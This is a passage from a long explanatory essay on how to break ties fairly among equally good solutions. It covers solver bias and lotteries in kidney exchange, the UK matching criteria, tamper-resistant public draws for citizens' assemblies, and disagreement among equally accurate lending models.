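Demeulemeester and colleagues use an example to show how a solver can be biased without anyone intending it. Five students want the last three places at a school, and two of them are twins who will only come together. The school can fill all three places with the three other students, or with the twins and any one of the others, which makes four possible selections.

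Two widely used commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, always choose the three other students on their default settings, whatever the order of the input. The twins therefore have no chance of a place, although three of the four optimal solutions include them. The school could instead draw lots, with a 40 per cent chance of taking the three other students and a 20 per cent chance of each combination that includes the twins. Every student would then have a 60 per cent chance of a place.

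The tests used Gurobi 9.1.1 and CPLEX 12.9, and newer versions may return a different solution. But any solver that always returns the same solution will leave out the same students every time.

### Four ways to draw lots

Before drawing lots, the programme has to find out which patients' outcomes depend on the draw. It starts with one optimal plan. For each patient in turn, it runs the solver to find the best plan that reverses that patient's outcome. If this plan has as many transplants as the first, the patient's outcome depends on the draw. With n patients, this takes at most n + 1 runs of the solver.

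Shortcuts in the search for optimal plans can give a false picture of which patients could get kidneys. Suppose any two of three patients can get kidneys, but not all three. A search that stops as soon as every patient has appeared in some plan might find only the plans for patients 1 and 2 and for patients 1 and 3. Patient 1 would then look certain to get a kidney, although the plan for patients 2 and 3 is equally good. Programmers also speed up solvers by discarding optimal solutions that seem redundant, which can remove the only plans that include a particular patient.

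The simplest rule is a uniform lottery, which gives every optimal plan the same chance. Its drawback is that a patient's chance depends on how many plans include that patient. The twins appear in three of the four school plans, so they would have a 75 per cent chance and the others only 50 per cent. No one knows a general method for running this lottery without counting all the optimal plans, and there can be a huge number of them.

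A leximin lottery makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Demeulemeester and colleagues compute it without listing every plan:

1. Start with a few optimal plans, and find the lottery over them that gives the worst-off patients the highest chance.
2. Work out which patients are holding that minimum down, and ask the solver for the optimal plan that does most for them.
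3. If this plan would raise the minimum, add it to the list and go back to step 1.
4. When no plan can raise the minimum any further, fix the chances of the patients who cannot do better, and repeat the process for the rest.

The Nash lottery maximises the product of the patients' chances. As with the randomised ambulance policies, only one set of chances is optimal, and the computation adds one plan at a time. At each stage it weights patients in inverse proportion to their current chances, so a patient with a 10 per cent chance counts five times as much as one with a 50 per cent chance.

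Random serial dictatorship puts the patients in a random order. The first patient rejects every plan that leaves them out. The second does the same with the plans that remain, unless that would leave none, and so on down the list. A solver can do this in a single run if the programmer adds a bonus worth half a transplant for including the first patient, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third, and so on. The bonuses add up to less than one transplant, so they never outweigh a real one. Each bonus is also larger than all the later ones together, so the solver follows the order. With the precision that Demeulemeester and colleagues used, a solver can handle about 16 patients per run, so longer lists take several runs.

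In the school example, the results depend on whether the twins count as two parties or as one:

| Rule | Each twin, if they count as two | Each other student | Twins, if they count as one | Each other student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's default | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform lottery | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Leximin | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Nash lottery | 60% | 60% | 37.5% | 75% |
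| Random serial dictatorship | 70% | 53% | 50% | 67% |

Counting the twins as one party reduces their chance of being chosen under the Nash lottery by more than a third. If some of the nations bargaining over an AI policy belonged to a bloc, whoever decided whether to count the bloc as one party or several could favour one side before the lottery took place.

### What the rules guarantee

Social choice theorists have worked out which fairness properties these rules have, and Demeulemeester and colleagues show that these results also apply to choices among optimal solutions. In the table, n is the number of parties whose outcome is open.

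| Property | Fixed choice | Uniform | Leximin | Random serial dictatorship | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the parties' names changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every party has a chance of at least 1/n | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If k parties win under exactly the same plans, each has a chance of at least k/n | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No other lottery is better for one party and worse for none | Depends | No | Yes | No | Yes |

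A fixed choice fails the 1/n test whenever no single plan satisfies everyone whose outcome is open, because someone then has no chance. It also fails the first test, because two patients in identical positions can get different results solely because of their order in the input file.

The k/n property protects groups. Suppose nine parties win only under plan A and one party wins only under plan B. Leximin gives each plan a 50 per cent chance, because that gives the worst-off party the best chance. The Nash lottery and random serial dictatorship both give plan A a 90 per cent chance. Which is fairer depends on whether nine people's claims should count for more than one person's. Such a lopsided case cannot arise when all the plans give the same number of transplants, so the choice between leximin and Nash probably matters less in kidney exchange than in other applications. The Nash lottery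 also satisfies two stronger conditions that protect groups whose interests only partly overlap.

An obvious objection to all these rules is that patients need kidneys, and a lottery gives them only a chance of getting one. *Adaptation, Comparison and Practical Implementation of Fairness Schemes in Kidney Exchange Programs* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2022) responds by citing research on games in which people accepted a fair procedure in place of a fair outcome. This support is limited because the players did not need a transplant. But no plan can give everyone a kidney, and always choosing the same plan produces outcomes just as unequal as a lottery does.

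### What the experiments found

Demeulemeester and colleagues tested the rules on simulated pools of 10 to 70 patient-donor pairs, with 50 pools of each size. They based the pools on the characteristics of the US population and allowed two-way and three-way swaps but no chains. The average computing times on a laptop, in seconds, were:

| | 30 pairs | 50 pairs | 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one optimal plan | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
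| Finding whose outcome is open | 0.16 | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| Leximin | 0.12 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Nash lottery | 0.27 | 0.97 | 14.4 |
| Uniform lottery, up to 1,000 plans | 16 | 78 | 116 |

Leximin and the Nash lottery need the results of the second row first, so the time for that row must be added to theirs. Random serial dictatorship doesn't need those results if every patient gets a place in the order. Times for the Nash lottery varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 seconds at 70 pairs. None of these delays would matter to a programme that runs its matching a few times a year.

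The fairness results differed much more. By design, leximin gives the worst-off patient the highest possible chance of being chosen, and the Nash lottery came close to it. Random serial dictatorship always gave the worst-off patient at least 40 per cent of the leximin chance, but the uniform lottery gave less than 5 per cent of it in 30 of the 50 largest pools.

Two quick fixes did even worse. One shuffled the order in which patients entered the solver, and the other added small random numbers to their weights. In almost all the pools of 70, each left at least one patient with less than 5 per cent of the leximin chance. Demeulemeester and colleagues estimated these chances from at most 1,000 runs per pool, which is enough to show that some patients had almost no chance of being chosen.

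Shuffling did better in a more recent study. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) object that current methods leave the choice of patients "up to the whims of solvers". They tested alternatives on 25 pools, each with 200 pairs and 10 altruistic donors, drawn from the records of a US programme. Leximin took about ten seconds per pool and gave pairs that the ordinary solver almost always excluded about a one-in-five chance of a transplant. Shuffling the variables and constraints did nearly as well. Compared with shuffling, leximin moved only 2.7 per cent of the total chance of a transplant from better-off pairs to worse-off ones.

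The two studies used different measures as well as different pools. Demeulemeester and colleagues measured how the worst-off patient fared, so one person with almost no chance is enough to give shuffling a very poor score. Chang and colleagues compared the chances of all the pairs. Shuffling therefore seems an easy way to help most of the neglected patients, but it guarantees nothing to any one of them.

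Chang and colleagues also simulated matching over time, treating the 25 pools as monthly arrivals and keeping unmatched pairs for the next round. With two-way swaps only, the ordinary solver and leximin each matched about 1,243 pairs in total, but leximin reduced the average wait among matched pairs from 3.71 to 3.52 months and the 90th-percentile wait from 11.1 to 10.4 months. Shuffling achieved almost the same reductions. When the programme also allowed three-way swaps, the average wait fell from 2.94 to 2.80 months. These gains are small, but they did not reduce the number of transplants.

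Chance alone would not usually exclude the same patient every month. *Fairness Without Discrimination*, in *Decision Analysis*, notes that exchange plans more often leave out patients with fewer compatible donors, who are still hard to match in the next round. A lottery cannot give these patients more compatible donors, but it can stop a solver from adding to their disadvantage by repeatedly choosing plans that exclude them.

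### When a fairer lottery costs transplants

If a programme allows only two-way swaps, it can be fair to individual patients without reducing the number of transplants. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005) studied this case in *Pairwise Kidney Exchange* and proposed both a fixed order of priority and a lottery that equalises patients' chances as far as possible. Any patient who can swap with somebody is in at least one plan with the maximum number of transplants. The most equal lottery over these plans also maximises the product of the chances, so leximin and Nash select the same chances for each patient.

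This no longer holds when three-way swaps are allowed, but they are too valuable to give up. In Chang and colleagues' pools, they raised the average number of patients who could get a kidney from 35 to 47, excluding chains.

Chang and colleagues show the conflict with four patients. Patients 1 and 2 can swap, or patients 2, 3 and 4 can make a three-way swap, but patient 2's donor can only give one kidney. Maximising transplants always selects the three-way swap, so a lottery over optimal plans gives patient 1 no chance at all. Once the lottery includes the two-way swap, the rules give different answers:

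| Rule | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patients 3 and 4 | Expected transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most transplants | 0% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Nash lottery | 33% | 100% | 67% | 2.67 |
| Leximin | 50% | 100% | 50% | 2.5 |

On average, leximin leads to half a transplant fewer than the maximum, and the Nash lottery to a third of a transplant fewer. Whether to accept that loss is a moral question. Patient 1 is excluded only because of who happens to be compatible with whom, but a programme that helps patient 1 will sometimes give kidneys to two people when it could have helped three.

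Chang and colleagues prove that, in larger pools, making room for a patient reduces the total by at most three transplants when swaps involve at most three pairs. The worst case occurs when the patient can take part only in a three-way swap and both of the other pairs in it already belong to separate three-way swaps. Making room for the patient then cancels six transplants and creates three. In about half of their 25 pools, accepting plans with one transplant fewer than the maximum was enough to give every patient who could take part in a two-way or three-way swap some chance of a kidney.

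Demeulemeester and colleagues extend their rules to near-optimal plans by adding a tolerance ε to one constraint. If the best plan has 50 transplants and ε is 2 per cent, plans with 49 also enter the lottery. The single-run version of random serial dictatorship no longer works, because its bonuses would favour the better plans. The programme has to run the solver once for each patient instead.

St-Arnaud and colleagues allow lotteries over all feasible plans, balancing fairness against the expected number of transplants. This can help patients who appear only in poor plans, but it can also select a very bad plan. Demeulemeester and colleagues avoid this with a tolerance that sets a minimum quality for every plan that could be chosen. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) treats individual fairness as a constraint on how widely patients' chances may vary.

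A wider tolerance helps patients only if the programme also controls how a plan is chosen within it. If a programme accepted plans with 49 transplants when 50 were possible, and still carried out the first plan the solver returned, it could lose a transplant without treating patients any more fairly.

### Breaking ties with a list of priorities

Most programmes prefer to break ties by criteria rather than by chance. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) tested how much such criteria can affect which patients are chosen. They asked 289 people to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, past drinking and general health. Participants most favoured a healthy 30-year-old who had one drink a month, and least favoured a 70-year-old who had had five drinks a day and whose skin cancer was in remission. Freedman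 and colleagues turned the answers into weights and used them only to choose between plans that achieved the maximum number of transplants.

In five-year simulations, about 61.7 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the weights. But with the weights, patients with the most popular profile got a kidney nearly twice as often as those with the least popular one. The weights mainly affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. Easier pairs matched at about the same rate as before.

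The size of the weights hardly mattered, because once plans tie on the main objective, even a tiny preference can decide between them. In the survey results, the favourite profile's weight was about four times that of the runner-up. When Freedman and colleagues kept the order of the profiles but made each weight only about a thousandth smaller than the one before, the outcomes were almost the same.

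The UK has the most explicit list. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs the UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme, which has about 300 recipients registered at any one time, according to Organ Donation Scotland's *The UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme*. Under NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the policy in force since April 2026, a matching run takes place every three months and applies five criteria in strict order:

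1. Make as many two-way exchanges as possible, counting any three-way exchange that contains a possible two-way exchange.
2. Maximise the total number of transplants.
3. Use as few three-way exchanges as possible.
4. Maximise the number of two-way exchanges contained in the three-way ones.
5. Maximise the total match score.

The list also covers chains that start with an altruistic donor. A three-way exchange that contains a two-way one is safer, because two of the transplants may still be possible if one pair drops out. *Paired and Altruistic Kidney Donation in the UK* (Manlove and O'Malley, 2015) describes how to express the UK criteria as an optimisation problem, and the scheme has used Manlove and O'Malley's software since July 2008. According to the University of Glasgow's *Algorithms for paired kidney donation*, the software identified 1,652 potential transplants between August 2013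 and December 2020.

The first criterion takes priority over the number of transplants, so the UK scheme can also give up transplants, but for reliability rather than equality. If no two of patients 2, 3 and 4 in the four-patient example can swap directly, the UK criteria would select the two-way swap. Patient 1 would be certain of a kidney, and patients 3 and 4 would get nothing. Maximising transplants would instead give kidneys to patients 3 and 4 and none to patient 1.

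The match score decides between plans that tie on the first four criteria. Each transplant earns 50 points for each earlier run the patient took part in, up to 50 if the patient's immune system would reject most donors, up to 15 for a good tissue match, and 3 if the two donors' ages are less than 20 years apart. Two earlier runs are worth more than all the other points combined. This works like the running totals that could keep the ambulance dispatcher fair, because patients who lose one close decision have an advantage in the next. Patients can also understand this reason for the choice, whereas a lottery treats someone who has waited two years the same as someone who joined last week.

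However, the points count only after the first four criteria. A patient who appears only in plans that do worse on those criteria can collect points for years without any effect. Since the plan with the highest total wins however small the margin, the three points for similar donor ages can determine who gets a kidney.

Rules about who enters the pool can matter as much as the tie-breakers. An altruistic donor can give a kidney directly to a high-priority patient on the national waiting list, or join the sharing scheme and start a chain of two or three transplants. In a paper for its Kidney Advisory Group, NHSBT (2026) reported that more of these donors' kidneys had gone to high-priority patients since it changed its measure of matching difficulty in 2024, which left fewer donors to start chains. The group had to vote on whether to keep this arrangement. Under the April 2026 policy, high-priority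 patients get first claim on these kidneys before the January and July matching runs but not before the April and October runs. The group will review the decision in February 2027. Kidney Care UK's *Kidney transplant patients will now get double matched blood* reports that 7,203 people were waiting for a kidney in August 2026 and that about 300 die waiting each year.

The UK list is close to a canonical rule, which is fixed in advance and permits exactly one answer. But NHSBT's matching criteria do not specify what happens if two plans tie on all five, so the choice could still depend on how the solver works. Such ties are probably rare, because the match score has many possible values. If outsiders could check the draw, random serial dictatorship could settle them with almost no computing time. NHSBT could also apply it to plans whose match scores differ by only a few points, so that a small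 difference in donors' ages would no longer decide the choice by itself.

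## Citizens' assemblies: drawing one valid panel by public lottery

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly chosen residents who hear from experts, discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Demeulemeester and colleagues treat panel selection as a special case of the problem they studied in kidney exchange, because many panels are equally acceptable and each includes different people. Some organisers hold their draws in public to show that nobody has rigged them, and patients would want the same assurance if a kidney programme settled its ties by lottery.

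### Why so many panels are valid

Organisers first write to thousands of randomly chosen people. Usually only 2 to 5 per cent volunteer, and some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more than others. To correct for this, organisers set quotas, which are lower and upper limits on how many panel members may have each trait. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and sometimes opinions on the topic. A panel is valid if it meets every quota.

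Suppose 60 women and 40 men volunteer for a ten-person panel that must have five of each. There are about 3.6 trillion valid panels. Further quotas reduce the number but usually leave far too many to list, and they don't rank the panels that remain.

The parties here are the volunteers, and each volunteer's payoff is the chance of getting a seat. Quotas make some inequality in these chances unavoidable. In this example, each man has a 12.5 per cent chance and each woman 8.3 per cent, because fewer men volunteered for the same number of seats.

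### Volunteers with almost no chance

Before 2021, organisers used selection programs that filled the panel one person at a time, picking at random at each step from the people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. These programs were useful because finding any valid panel is a hard computing problem, but nobody controlled each person's resulting chance of being chosen.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, ran one of these greedy programs 10,000 times on each of ten real pools of volunteers from Europe and North America. They compared it with a replacement that uses leximin, the rule from the kidney lotteries that raises the lowest chance first. Six of the pools show the pattern:

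| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, greedy program | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |

The greedy program did reasonably well only in the pool of 70, where the quotas were mild. In the other nine pools, some volunteers had almost no chance of being selected. They tended to have several traits overrepresented among the volunteers.

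By a rough calculation, such people cannot make up for this by volunteering more often. In the median pool, the average chance of selection was more than 100 times the lowest, so a person with the lowest chance would have to volunteer more than 100 times as often as the average person to have the same overall chance of serving. Since the average person volunteers at least 2 per cent of the time, the person with the lowest chance would have to volunteer more than 200 per cent of the time, which is impossible.

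The leximin program computes each volunteer's chance of selection before it draws a panel. Like the kidney programs, it builds a lottery one panel at a time. It can leave out nearly all of the trillions of possible panels because the rule depends only on the volunteers' individual chances. By a theorem of Carathéodory, a lottery over no more panels than there are volunteers can produce any achievable set of chances.

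In the median pool, 46 per cent of volunteers had a lower chance of selection under the greedy program than any volunteer had under leximin. Leximin took between one second and 67 minutes to run on a laptop. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, had used it to select more than 40 panels.

### Turning chances into numbered balls

The leximin program's lottery gives each panel its own probability, and a computer normally makes the draw out of sight. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia) converts this lottery into a draw that anyone can follow. The organisers publish a list of, say, 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, with codes in place of names. Some panels may appear more than once. Volunteers can count the entries that include them and divide by 1,000 to get their chance of being selected. Lottery machines then draw three digits, and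 the panel with that number serves.

A small example shows what the conversion costs. Suppose a two-person panel needs one graduate and one non-graduate. Ann, Ben and Cat are graduates, and Dev, Eve and Fay are not. The fairest lottery gives everyone a one-in-three chance, for instance by giving three separate pairs a third each. Ten balls do not divide evenly by three, so one pair gets an extra ball:

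| Balls | Panel | Each member's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Ann and Dev | 40% |
| 4, 5, 6 | Ben and Eve | 30% |
| 7, 8, 9 | Cat and Fay | 30% |

With 1,000 numbers, the pairs would get 334, 333 and 333, so their chances would be almost equal. The organisers could also pick at random which pair gets the extra number. Everyone's chance over the two steps would then be exactly one in three, although spectators would see only the second.

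Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia prove that for a panel of k people there is always a list of m panels that keeps every volunteer's chance of selection within k/m of the original. With 1,000 panels, that is 3.5 percentage points for 35 seats and 11 points for 110 seats. An 11-point bound would allow a volunteer's chance to fall from 2.6 per cent to zero. Another of their bounds, based on the number of different trait combinations among the volunteers, is tighter in most real pools.

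The measured losses were much smaller than either bound. Across 11 real pools, the best lists of 1,000 panels lowered the smallest chance of selection by at most 0.21 percentage points. The largest loss was in the pool of 1,727 volunteers, where the smallest chance fell by about a twelfth. A longer list would reduce this loss, and a list ten times as long requires drawing only one more ball.

In 2020 the organisation of by for* used this method to draw an assembly in Michigan, and volunteers could look up how many of the 1,000 panels they were on. The German parliament, the Bundestag, did something similar for its first citizens' assembly, on food policy. According to Bürgerrat's *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023), the parliament invited 19,327 people and 2,220 volunteered. An algorithm compiled 1,000 possible panels of 160 people. On 21 July 2023 the parliament's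 president, Bärbel Bas, drew number 187 while volunteers watched live.

### What spectators can check

A properly run public draw proves that every panel on the list had the same chance, but not that the list was fair, as Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia acknowledge. If a volunteer appears on all 1,000 panels, observers can't tell from the list whether that person is the only one who can fill a certain quota or is a friend of the organisers.

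A mathematical proof could settle part of this, as the dual bound did for near-optimal policies. The proof assigns each volunteer a weight, and the weights add up to one. In any lottery over valid panels, the weighted average of the volunteers' chances equals the average total weight of the panels drawn. If no valid panel has a total weight above v, no lottery can therefore give everyone a chance above v. In the small example, each graduate gets a weight of one-third. Every valid panel has exactly one graduate and so a total weight of one-third, which means no list can raise the lowest chance above one-third.

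For a real pool, a program would have to confirm that no valid panel exceeds v, and outsiders would need the volunteers' data to repeat the check. Organisers have good reasons to keep those data private. Flanigan and colleagues, for example, could not publish their ten pools because readers might have identified the participants.

Organisers still have some choice over the list even when the chances are as fair as possible. Suppose Ann and Dev are both farmers and each pair has a third of the numbers. The list above then has one panel that is all farmers and two with none. If the organisers pair Ann with Eve and Ben with Dev, two of the panels have one farmer each and none has two. Everyone's chance of being chosen is one in three with either list. Somebody who wants an all-farmer panel, or wants to prevent one, can choose the list accordingly, and no volunteer would notice by counting.

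de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, measured a version of this problem in real pools. They removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and calculated how often the selected panels would still satisfy it by luck. In many cases the leximin program's panels never did. The program uses only a few panels, and whichever ones it happens to find can exclude a balanced panel on any trait that nobody thought to protect.

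Their alternative gives every valid panel the same chance. It is equivalent to drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel passes, but much faster. The quotas and the pool fully determine the lottery, so the organisers have no list to choose, although treating all valid panels alike is itself a decision. The program worked on 78 of 86 real pools.

This approach is less fair to individuals. Across 47 pools, the lowest chance of selection averaged 3.4 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent under leximin. A second program keeps everyone's leximin chances but otherwise makes the lottery as random as possible. It produced panels with about 10 per cent more distinct combinations of traits than the ordinary leximin program. But it needs far more computation, and ran successfully within the time limit on only 48 of the 86 pools. In April 2026 de Azevedo and Gölz were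 preparing to add the simpler program to Panelot, a free website for organisers.

### The redraw problem

Random draws protect volunteers only if the organisers cannot repeat them. Ann has a 40 per cent chance with the ten balls above. If the organisers favour her and can draw up to three times in private until they get a result that includes her, her chance rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. An outcome with a 10 per cent chance becomes 90 per cent likely if they can draw up to 22 times, which a computer can do almost instantly. Testing the machine would not reveal the repeated draws, because each one is still random.

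Organisers can manipulate the list in the same way. If the program that compiles it makes random choices, they can run it many times and publish the version that suits them best, even if the public draw that follows is conducted honestly.

To prevent this, the organisers have to commit themselves in the right order:

1. Publish the quotas, the program and the rules of the draw.
2. Publish the final list.
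3. Generate the random number in public, at a time announced beforehand.
4. Accept the first result.

If the number is drawn before the list is fixed, the organisers can put their preferred panel at that number. The rules also have to cover accidents, so that if a machine jams after two digits, someone who dislikes those digits cannot demand a new draw.

Organisers who want to keep the list private until the draw can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that a standard program computes from the file. Finding a different list with the same hash is practically impossible, so anyone can later confirm that the organisers did not change the list.

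The random number can come from lottery machines or from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. NIST, the US standards agency, started one in 2013. A beacon lets people check the draw from anywhere, even years later, but they have to trust that its operator did not learn the number early and leak it. A beacon can also supply the random choices used to compile the list. If the organisers announce in advance that their program will use the beacon's number from noon next Tuesday, the program can produce only one list.

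Two parties that trust neither each other nor a beacon can generate the number together. Suppose the towns of Ashby and Burton need a number from 0 to 999. Each town secretly picks one, combines it with a long random string, and publishes a hash of the result. The string prevents anyone from finding the number by trying all 1,000 possibilities. Then both towns reveal what they picked. If Ashby chose 641 and Burton 502, the total is 1,143, and they use the last three digits, 143. Every result is equally likely as long as at least one town picked at random.

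The town that reveals second has an advantage, because it knows the result before it reveals its own number and can claim a technical fault if it dislikes that result. If the claim leads to a new draw, the chance of an outcome the town prefers rises from 50 to 75 per cent, assuming even odds in each draw. The agreement therefore has to make refusing to reveal at least as bad as losing. Towns can enforce such a penalty in court, but rival nations would find it harder to enforce.

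### Who sets the quotas

Whoever sets the quotas decides how many seats each group gets, and the draw decides who fills them. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real pool. An assembly on climate policy has ten seats. In the population, 20 per cent of people are less concerned about climate change, but only 4 of the 100 volunteers are. Without a quota, a fair draw would give this group 0.4 seats on average. A quota in proportion to the population gives it two, whichever valid panel is drawn. Setting a quota for climate concern therefore shifts 1.6 of the ten seats on average.

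That quota is easy to defend because it makes the panel more like the public. But organisers can set quotas on only a few traits, and they choose which ones. The Bundestag's criteria were state, size of municipality, gender, age, education and attitude towards vegan or vegetarian food. A farming lobby might have asked for a quota on occupation.

If quotas are set before anyone volunteers, organisers can't fit them to particular people. The *Bürgergutachten* (2024), the assembly's report to the Bundestag, dates the decision to set up the assembly to 10 May 2023, about a month before the invitations went out. That decision also fixed the criteria. However, the Bundestag's description of the process requires panels to meet them only as far as possible, so somebody may still have to decide which to relax.

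In one of the ten pools in the 2021 study, no panel could meet all of the organisers' targets. The organisers had ranked the targets by importance, so the researchers could relax the least important one just enough to make a panel possible. A ranking published in advance would leave little room for favouritism. Panelot's planned screen would instead show organisers which quotas are hard to satisfy so that they can adapt them, but an organiser who changes a quota after seeing the pool also changes which volunteers are likely to be selected.

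### Volunteers who misreport their traits

Volunteers can also influence the draw, because organisers mostly rely on what they report about themselves. In the climate example, a more concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight seats and has an 8 per cent chance of being chosen. By claiming to be less concerned, they join four others competing for two seats and have a 40 per cent chance. If they are drawn, the less concerned group loses one of its seats. Nobody can check an opinion, and it is easy to guess which opinions will be rare among the volunteers.

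Any method that corrects for an unbalanced pool creates some incentive to lie, but leximin can make it much stronger. Suppose half of a panel must be worried about the climate and half must drive to work. Many worried non-drivers volunteer, along with a few worried drivers and a few unworried non-drivers, but no unworried drivers. Worried drivers must then fill all the drivers' seats, which also fills all the seats for worried people, so worried non-drivers have no chance of being selected.

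Now one worried non-driver claims to be an unworried driver. A panel that includes this person has room for one real worried non-driver. Leximin raises the lowest chances as far as possible, so it puts the liar on every panel to give all the others some chance. The liar's chance rises from zero to 100 per cent, however large the pool is. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues prove that the Nash rule has the same weakness.

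The researchers tested a simple strategy on eight real pools, in which a volunteer claims the most underrepresented value of every trait. Leximin and Nash remained highly vulnerable even when the researchers copied each pool until there were 100 volunteers per seat. Rules that penalise high chances of selection did much better. The most robust, minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible. Under fairly mild conditions, the most a liar can gain under minimax shrinks in proportion to k/n for k seats and n volunteers, and no rule can guarantee a faster rate. But minimax does nothing to raise low chances, and in each of the eight pools it gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection.

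Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks. It minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance.

They tested it on nine real pools. In four of them, the quotas meant that at least one volunteer had to be on every panel, so no rule could lower the highest chance of selection. The other five allow a comparison. The table gives the lowest chance as a percentage of the best achievable minimum, and the highest chance as a multiple of the smallest achievable maximum.

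| Pool | Minimax, lowest chance | Leximin, highest chance | Goldilocks, lowest chance | Goldilocks, highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.00 | 72% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0% | 1.33 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.17 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 25% | 1.11 | 100% | 1.09 |
| 7 | 0% | 3.50 | 70% | 1.38 |

Goldilocks came close to the best value on both measures in three of the five pools. In the other two, its lowest chance was nearly 30 per cent below the best possible, but its highest chance was still much closer to the best possible than leximin's. Converting its chances into a list of 1,000 panels changed them very little. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that giving every valid panel the same chance also limits manipulation at the best possible rate, under assumptions similar to those for minimax.

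Organisers can also reduce the incentive without changing the rule by recruiting more volunteers, putting more effort into reaching groups that seldom respond, or dropping quotas on traits that people can easily lie about. However, the pool often differs most from the public on those traits, so dropping the quotas can make the panel less representative.

How often volunteers lie about themselves is unknown. The organisers who spoke to Baharav and Flanigan had seen volunteers claim to belong to marginalised groups, especially where this was hard to check, and thought people usually acted alone. That may change if assemblies gain more power.

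### Replacing people who drop out

Some of the people drawn will decline or leave, and whoever picks their replacements is also a selector. The Bundestag's organisers named substitutes to keep the panel within the criteria, but many different substitutes can do that. Panel 187 had 160 members, but 113 people took part when the assembly voted on its recommendations in January 2024, according to the Bundestag's evaluation.

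Researchers have only recently studied how to handle panel members dropping out. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, point out that existing methods do not say how to choose substitutes. They use data from past assemblies to estimate who is likely to drop out, then choose the substitutes who would best keep the panel representative. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, instead choose the original panel so that it should remain representative after people leave. Neither approach stops an organiser from choosing between equally suitable substitutes. Organisers could remove that choice by publishing an ordered list of substitutes with each numbered panel, so that the public draw that selects the panel also sets the order of its substitutes.

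## Lending and hiring models: choosing among equally accurate predictors

Banks use statistical models to predict who will repay a loan, and employers use them to predict who will do well in a job. Many models usually predict almost equally well but would approve different people, just as many valid panels for an assembly would include different volunteers. The organisers of an assembly can publish their panels and draw one in public. A developer, however, normally trains some models and discards all but one, and applicants never learn that another model would have approved them.

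### How equally accurate models can disagree

The parties here are the applicants, or groups of applicants such as men and women, and a party's payoff is its chance of approval. The developer is the selector. Researchers call the near-optimal set of models the Rashomon set, a name that the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a murder. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, define it as

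R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε}.

H is the class of models being considered, such as all neural networks of a given design. L(h) is the prediction error of model h on a fixed set of data, h₀ is the baseline model with the lowest error, and ε is the tolerance. For complex models, usually nobody can prove that h₀ is the best in its class, so in practice ε is measured from the best model found.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and 300 in each group would repay. Model A approves 50 men who would default and refuses 50 women who would repay, but is right about everyone else. Model B makes the same mistakes with the sexes reversed.

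| | Accuracy | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Model B | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The models disagree about 200 of the 1,000 applicants. This is the most that two models with 90 per cent accuracy can disagree, because one must be wrong wherever they differ and each is wrong only 100 times. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, no matter who is harmed, so payoffs can vary widely even at zero tolerance, as they can with the equal-weight sum in the ambulance case.

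### How much retrained models differ

Real models from one training process are more alike than A and B, but they still differ because training involves random choices, such as which records to learn from and in what order. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by retraining models thousands of times, using three public datasets, including mortgage applications in New York, and three common prediction methods. For each combination of dataset and method, they drew a sample of 3,000 people, trained 5,000 models on different parts of it, and repeated the procedure with 45 samples. They then compared approval rates for white people and everyone else.

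The gap between the two groups' approval rates was often about 20 percentage points larger in the most unequal model than in the least unequal one. Accuracy almost always varied by less than 5 points across the models. In most cases a developer could have picked the model with the smallest gap and lost very little accuracy. The main exception was one method on the mortgage data, where the most equal model might have been about 5 points less accurate.

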